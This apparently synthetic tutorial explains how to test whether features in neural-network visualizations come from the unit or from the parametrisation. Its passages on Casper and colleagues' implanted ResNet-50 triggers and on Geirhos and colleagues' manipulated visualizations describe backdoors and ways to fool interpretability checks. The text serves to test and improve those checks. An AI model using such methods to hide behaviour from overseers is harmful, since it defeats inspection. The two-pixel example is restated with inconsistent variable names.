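A researcher can test whether a mirror symmetry or a smooth outline comes from the unit or the parametrisation by changing one of them and checking whether the pattern remains. The table lists seven tests, roughly from least to most demanding. A pattern passes a test if the result is what one would expect of a pattern that excites the unit.

| Test | What passing shows | What failing shows |
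|---|---|---|
| Compare the activation with that of a pixel-optimised image | The picture contains enough to excite the unit strongly | The picture lacks something the unit responds to, or the pixel search found noise |
| Remove the pattern | The activation depends on the pattern | The pattern adds little while the rest of the picture is present |
| Repeat the search with other seeds and parametrisations | No single starting point or parametrisation explains the pattern | The pattern needs a particular start or parametrisation |
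| Shift or rotate the coordinate frame | The pattern's position or orientation doesn't come from the frame | The pattern moves with the frame |
| Visualise a unit with a known preference | The method can draw that preference without adding the pattern | The method adds the pattern, or misses a real preference |
| Visualise an untrained network | Training contributes to the pattern | The pattern appears without training |
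| Try a second model | The picture also excites another model | The picture may exploit a quirk of the first model |

### Comparing activations

The first test needs the unit's most exciting image (MEI) from an ordinary pixel search, for which Baroni and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of Adam. The relative activation that Bashiri and colleagues use to compare neurons can then serve as a score for the coordinate network's picture:

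(α − α₀)/(α_MEI − α₀)

Here α is the unit's activation for the picture, and α₀ and α_MEI are again its activations for a grey image and for the MEI. If the grey image gives 2, the MEI 12 and the picture 11, the score is (11 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.9. Dividing 11 by 12 gives 0.92, so subtracting the baseline makes little difference in this case. If the grey image gave 10, the ratio would still be 0.92, but the score would be 0.5.

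Both images must have the same mean and contrast. If a unit's activation above baseline grows in proportion to contrast, a picture with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 1.33 against the same picture at 0.15. A score above 1 at equal contrast means the pixel search missed the best image and needs more steps or a different starting image.

A low score can have two causes. The coordinate network may be unable to draw what the unit responds to, such as a grating with ten cycles. In an image classifier, the pixel search may also have found noise that excites the unit far more than any photograph does. If the noise gives an activation of 102 instead of 12, the same picture scores 0.09. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observed a large gap of this kind between the activations that visualizations and photographs produced in a ResNet-50. It therefore helps to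 measure the activation for the strongest photographs as well. A picture that scores 0.09 against noise but activates the unit more than every photograph does still contains something the unit responds to.

A high score shows that the picture is sufficient to excite the unit, but not that every part of it matters. Suppose the unit adds up weighted pixels, a grey image gives zero, and every image must have a norm of 1. Let w be the MEI and v a pattern that is orthogonal to w, so that the unit ignores it. The image

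x = 0.9w + 0.44v

has a norm of about 1 and scores 0.9. The useless pattern v holds 19 per cent of the picture's energy and is almost half as strong as w, so a viewer would certainly notice it. Even at a score of 0.99, v could be a seventh as strong as w. Without a limit on the norm, the score says nothing at all about such a pattern, because the unit is indifferent to it at any strength.

### Removing parts

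The next step is to remove a part of the picture and measure the activation again. In the example, removing v leaves the activation at 0.9, while removing w reduces it to zero. Restoring the original contrast after removing v raises the activation to 1, because all the contrast now goes to w. Both measurements are useful, because the activation before rescaling shows what the part contributed, and the activation afterwards shows whether the part's contrast would have raised the activation more elsewhere.

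Removing a part means covering it with something neutral. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in photographs with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They used the network to find the positions where the cover left the activation highest and lowest. The same scan works on a visualization and needs no new search. A square's sharp edges may themselves excite or suppress a unit, so a cover with soft edges is safer.

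Removing one part of a picture at a time can fail to show which parts matter if some are redundant. Suppose a unit takes the strongest response at any position, and its picture shows two identical eyes. Removing either eye leaves the activation unchanged while removing both destroys it, so single removals would wrongly suggest that the unit doesn't respond to eyes. Testing each part alone, as well as removing it, avoids this mistake.

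Every copy of a motif contributes to a channel's activation, so it helps to compare the increase from one copy with the increase from two. If one copy raises the activation by 4 and two raise it by 8, the channel is adding their separate effects. If two raise it by 12, the channel is also responding to the combination.

Symmetry and smoothness are properties of the whole picture, so covering a region doesn't remove them. A researcher can break a symmetry by replacing the right half with the right half of a picture generated from another seed, or test smoothness by adding fine texture at equal contrast. Both are reasoned extensions of the removal test. They also change more than the property in question, so a fall in activation is weaker evidence than an unchanged activation.

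### Other seeds and parametrisations

Repeating the search with new random seeds shows which details depend on the starting point, but it can't reveal a bias that all the runs share. A few runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a pattern appears. If it appears in five runs out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 55 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74 per cent.

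A different parametrisation is a better test if it lacks the suspected bias. To test a mirror symmetry, it may be enough to replace Lucid's squared arctangents with plain ones. To test smooth shapes, pixels are a better comparison than scaled waves, which also favour coarse patterns. The objective, contrast, optimiser and random shifts should stay the same, or the comparison will mix several causes.

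If the pattern disappears when the search uses pixels, the coordinate network may have added it, or the pixel search may have failed to assemble a large, connected shape. One way to tell is to start a pixel search from the finished picture and keep the norm fixed. In the example with w and v, each step adds some of w and then scales the image back to its old norm, so v fades. A pattern that contributes to the activation should persist. This is also reasoning from the formula, and in a classifier the continued search may add noise faster than it removes the useless pattern.

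### Moving the coordinate frame

With a coordinate network, the program can also shift or rotate every position (x, y) before it enters the network, and then run a new search. The unit receives only the finished image, so the patterns that activate it don't depend on the coordinate frame.

If a coordinate network receives |x| instead of x, every picture it produces is symmetric about the line x = 0. Adding 0.5 to every horizontal coordinate moves this line about 32 pixels to the left in a 224-pixel image on Lucid's grid. Rotating the frame by 30° tilts the line by 30°. If the symmetry in the picture shifts and tilts with the line, it comes from the coordinate network. The same test applies to rings from a radius input and to stripes from waves that run only along the axes.

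The test requires running the optimisation again after moving the coordinate frame. Bashiri and colleagues align neurons by transforming the coordinates of a fitted network, but this moves the whole image, so it can't show whether a pattern comes from the unit or the parametrisation. A motif's position is also uninformative for a channel, because a channel responds to the motif equally wherever it appears. A single neuron at a fixed position gives a clearer result.

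The test only detects biases that are tied to the frame. Lucid draws its first-layer weights from a normal distribution that favours no direction, so rotating the frame has much the same effect as choosing a new seed. A preference for smooth shapes stays the same under any rotation, so the test can't detect it. The argument for this test is based on how coordinate networks work, not on published trials.

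### Units with known preferences

A researcher who builds the unit knows in advance which image should activate it most. The simplest such unit measures how well an image matches a chosen template, such as a single eye to the left of the centre. At fixed contrast, the template itself activates the unit most. If the search returns two eyes, the parametrisation or the search has added the second one.

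Baroni and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated neurons, and the coordinate network mostly recovered the neurons' invariances. But the neurons were all built from Gabors, smooth, compact patterns that a coordinate network can produce easily. A template with fine texture or an irregular outline would be a harder test.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a ResNet-50 to respond to twelve known triggers: four patches, four natural objects and four styles that changed the look of the whole image. They did this by relabelling a small share of the training images that contained a trigger. The network learned, for example, to classify many photographs containing a fork as cicadas, and a red wolf with a strawberry patch as a goose.

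The team then used nine methods to make pictures that might reveal the triggers. Each method produced 100 pictures per trigger, and the team kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. For each method, 100 people saw these pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Pictures of the class output made with a coordinate network were among the best on average for identifying triggers, while pictures of the same outputs made with a Fourier parametrisation were among the worst. No method reached 50 per cent accuracy on average.

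The choice of parametrisation can therefore affect whether people discover a preference that is definitely there. This doesn't show that coordinate networks are better in general, because several of the triggers were compact objects with bold shapes, such as a smiley face and a green star, which may suit them. The two kinds of search may also have differed in their random shifts, since Lucid's examples turn these off for coordinate networks.

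None of the methods helped people find the style triggers. When the team applied one of these, the texture of elephant skin, to test photographs, the network classified every one as "ice cream". Failing to find a pattern in a visualization is therefore poor evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues recommend combining methods because each has a different prior. They also warn that implanted triggers tend to produce unusually strong associations, so ordinary preferences may be harder to find.

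### Untrained networks and second models

Another control is to give the studied network random weights and repeat the search. A pattern that appears again can't depend on training. It may come from the parametrisation or from the network's architecture, since strides and pooling create checkerboards even before training. If a pixel search on the same untrained network doesn't produce the pattern, the parametrisation is the more likely source.

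An even simpler control leaves out the studied network and maximises the match between the image and a fixed pattern of random noise, r. The best image at fixed contrast is r itself, which has no structure. A coordinate network's first small step changes the image by ηJJᵀr, which is r blurred by the tangent kernel, so any shapes in the early image come from the parametrisation. Cadena and colleagues used random weights to show that training increases tolerance, but the case for using untrained networks to isolate a parametrisation's style again rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

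The pattern's absence from the controls shows that training matters, but the parametrisation may still contribute. For instance, a trained unit might respond to many kinds of edge, and the coordinate network might always produce curved ones.

Showing a picture to a second model tests whether its effect depends on a quirk of the first. The 89 per cent result for the macaque neurons came from such a test, but both sides of the comparison used coordinate networks. Also showing the second model pictures from a pixel search would test the parametrisation. Recordings from living neurons, like those Ding and colleagues made in mice, are an even stronger test.

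Image classifiers trained on the same classes all have an output for a class such as "volcano", but a hidden channel in one network usually has no obvious counterpart in another. Reinbold and Westermann (2020) also caution in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* that an image optimal for one network will not be optimal for another, and may not even be close. A low activation in the second network is therefore weak evidence against the pattern, particularly if the image contains fine noise.

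### Recovering the objective from the picture

Feature visualization ordinarily starts from an objective, which may be one channel or a weighted mix of channels, and produces an image. Reinbold and Westermann started from the image and tried to recover the mix.

At the end of a successful search, the gradient is close to zero, because no small change to the parameters raises the objective any further. The method therefore recovers the mix of channels an image was made for by finding the mix whose gradient is smallest at the finished image. It was tested on 300 images, made for mixes of the 512 channels in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. A mix can be treated as a direction in a space with one axis per channel, so the error is an angle, where 0° means a perfect recovery and 90° means no relation. The recovered mixes were about 10° from the true ones. Reading off how strongly the image excited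 each channel gave an error of about 45°, because the images also excited many channels outside the objective.

They then compared pixels, plain Fourier waves and Fourier waves scaled to favour low frequencies, on GoogLeNet and on a second classifier, DenseNet. The pictures looked notably different, but the method recovered the objectives about equally well from all three.

This shows that someone who has the network and can compute gradients can identify an image's objective, whatever the image looks like. A person looking at the picture has neither. The method can work as well on noise that means nothing to a viewer as on a clear shape, so equal recovery doesn't make the parametrisations equally informative to people.

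Recovery also does not show which visible parts belong to the unit. In the two-pixel example where the unit responds most strongly at x₁ = 1, the gradient is zero at both (1, 0) and (1, 0.8). The method could identify the unit from either image without showing that the second pixel is irrelevant.

The result is also limited to three parametrisations that can each draw any image. Reinbold and Westermann did not test a coordinate network. Their objective included a factor that discouraged the image from exciting other channels. Without this factor, and with more than 256 of the GoogLeNet channels included, most of the recovered mixes were perpendicular to the true ones.

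### What people learn from the pictures

Testing whether a picture informs people requires experiments with people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked ten participants to predict how channels in GoogLeNet would behave. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that gave it very low activation, then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel strongly.

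Participants shown synthetic images made by Olah and colleagues' method were right 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With natural photographs instead, they were right 92 per cent of the time and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without examples, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right about 64 per cent of the time with a single synthetic image and 73 per cent with a single photograph. Experts did no better than lay people.

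The 82 per cent is evidence that the pictures contain information about individual channels, because a style shared by every channel wouldn't help anyone choose between two photographs. But the experiment made the choice as easy as possible by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's range. The natural examples also had an advantage, since they were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how networks treat natural images. That is reasonable for most uses, though it leaves open whether synthetic images are better at revealing an unnatural preference.

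Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder. They recruited 323 people online and showed each person one of four kinds of example images, or none. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would excite the channel more. Anyone who knows what the channel responds to should be able to tell which square hides it.

Participants who saw synthetic images chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw no examples. Natural photographs, a mixture of synthetic and natural images, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch all gave 66 to 67 per cent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given about 63 per cent. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants.

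People who have seen a channel's visualizations are therefore not very good at judging which part of a photograph matters to it. The researchers tested photographs, not visualizations, but the result is a good reason to measure the effect in the removal test rather than guess it from the picture. Neither experiment included coordinate networks, so the accuracies may not carry over to them.

### Do visualizations take the same path as photographs?

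Geirhos and colleagues checked whether a visualization for a class activates the same parts of the network as photographs of that class. If the "cat" output depends on channels for paws and fur, a good visualization for that output should activate those channels too.

They tested class outputs of GoogLeNet, again with pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method. For each layer, they measured the similarity of two images by rank correlation, which compares which parts of the layer respond more strongly to each image. They then scaled the scores so that two photographs of the same class averaged 1 and two of different classes averaged 0.

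In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0, meaning that a "cat" visualization was no more like a cat photograph than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza was. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, but argue that it should at least match them in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

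They describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. The method of *Feature Accentuation* did well on a similar comparison but still added school-bus details to the iguana, so passing the check doesn't show that a particular pattern belongs to the unit. Failing it is informative about natural images, but the unit may still respond to the pattern by another route. Running the check on pictures of the same unit from several parametrisations would show how much of the mismatch each parametrisation causes.

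Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show unrelated patterns while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

### Why there is no general guarantee

The same paper proves that visualizations can't be reliable for every network. The proof concerns how well a user can predict a unit's activation for an image if they already know exactly which other images give the unit its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are.

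If the activation ranges from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5, or half the range. The theorem states that no other way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error, even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit, there is another with the same two extreme images, and the same activations on them, for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. A related theorem shows that the user can't even reliably tell whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

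A two-pixel image shows how this can happen. Let each brightness lie between 0 and 1, and compare the units

a(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
b(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Two simple units can each add up two weighted pixels, x and y, whose values range from 0 to 1. One computes 0.9x + 0.1y and the other computes 0.1x + 0.9y. Both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so a perfect search gives the same pictures for both. But the image (1, 0) gives 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. Among the cases that Geirhos and colleagues list, such pictures allow exact prediction of a unit's activation only if the activation is constant or a straight-line function of a single input.

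The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, so it is compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that visualizations help people predict real channels most of the time. It also assumes that the user has only the two extreme images. Removing pixel 2 from the best image distinguishes the units above, because the activation falls to 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. This measurement doesn't give a general guarantee either, but it supplies information that no picture of the maximum contains.

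Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining it with other methods, such as looking at natural examples.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a picture only if they know how the researchers made and chose it. For a coordinate network, a paper should give:

- the range of the coordinates and the exact input formula, including any Fourier features, their σ and whether the sine contains 2π
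- the number and width of the layers, the activation functions, the starting weights and biases, and any extra inputs such as the radius or a latent variable
- the function that limits the colours, and any fixed mean, contrast or norm, including whether the program clips pixels
- the objective, with any penalties or diversity terms, and whether it uses a neuron, a channel or a class output
- the optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and stopping rule, and all random shifts, rotations or crops
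- the size of the image during the search and the size at which the paper prints it
- the number of runs for each unit, and how the researchers chose the ones on display
- the activations for the picture, a grey image, the pixel-optimised MEI and the strongest photographs, with the contrast of each
- the same unit's picture under at least one parametrisation with a different bias
- the results of removing any part that the paper's interpretation depends on

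Most of these items fit in an appendix, but the number of runs and the method of selection belong next to the picture. For example, Casper and colleagues state that they kept ten pictures out of 100, so readers know that those in the survey were not typical. The comparison picture should also be easy to find, because most readers can't tell from a list of settings what kind of image the parametrisation tends to produce. Published code is the best record of the smaller details.
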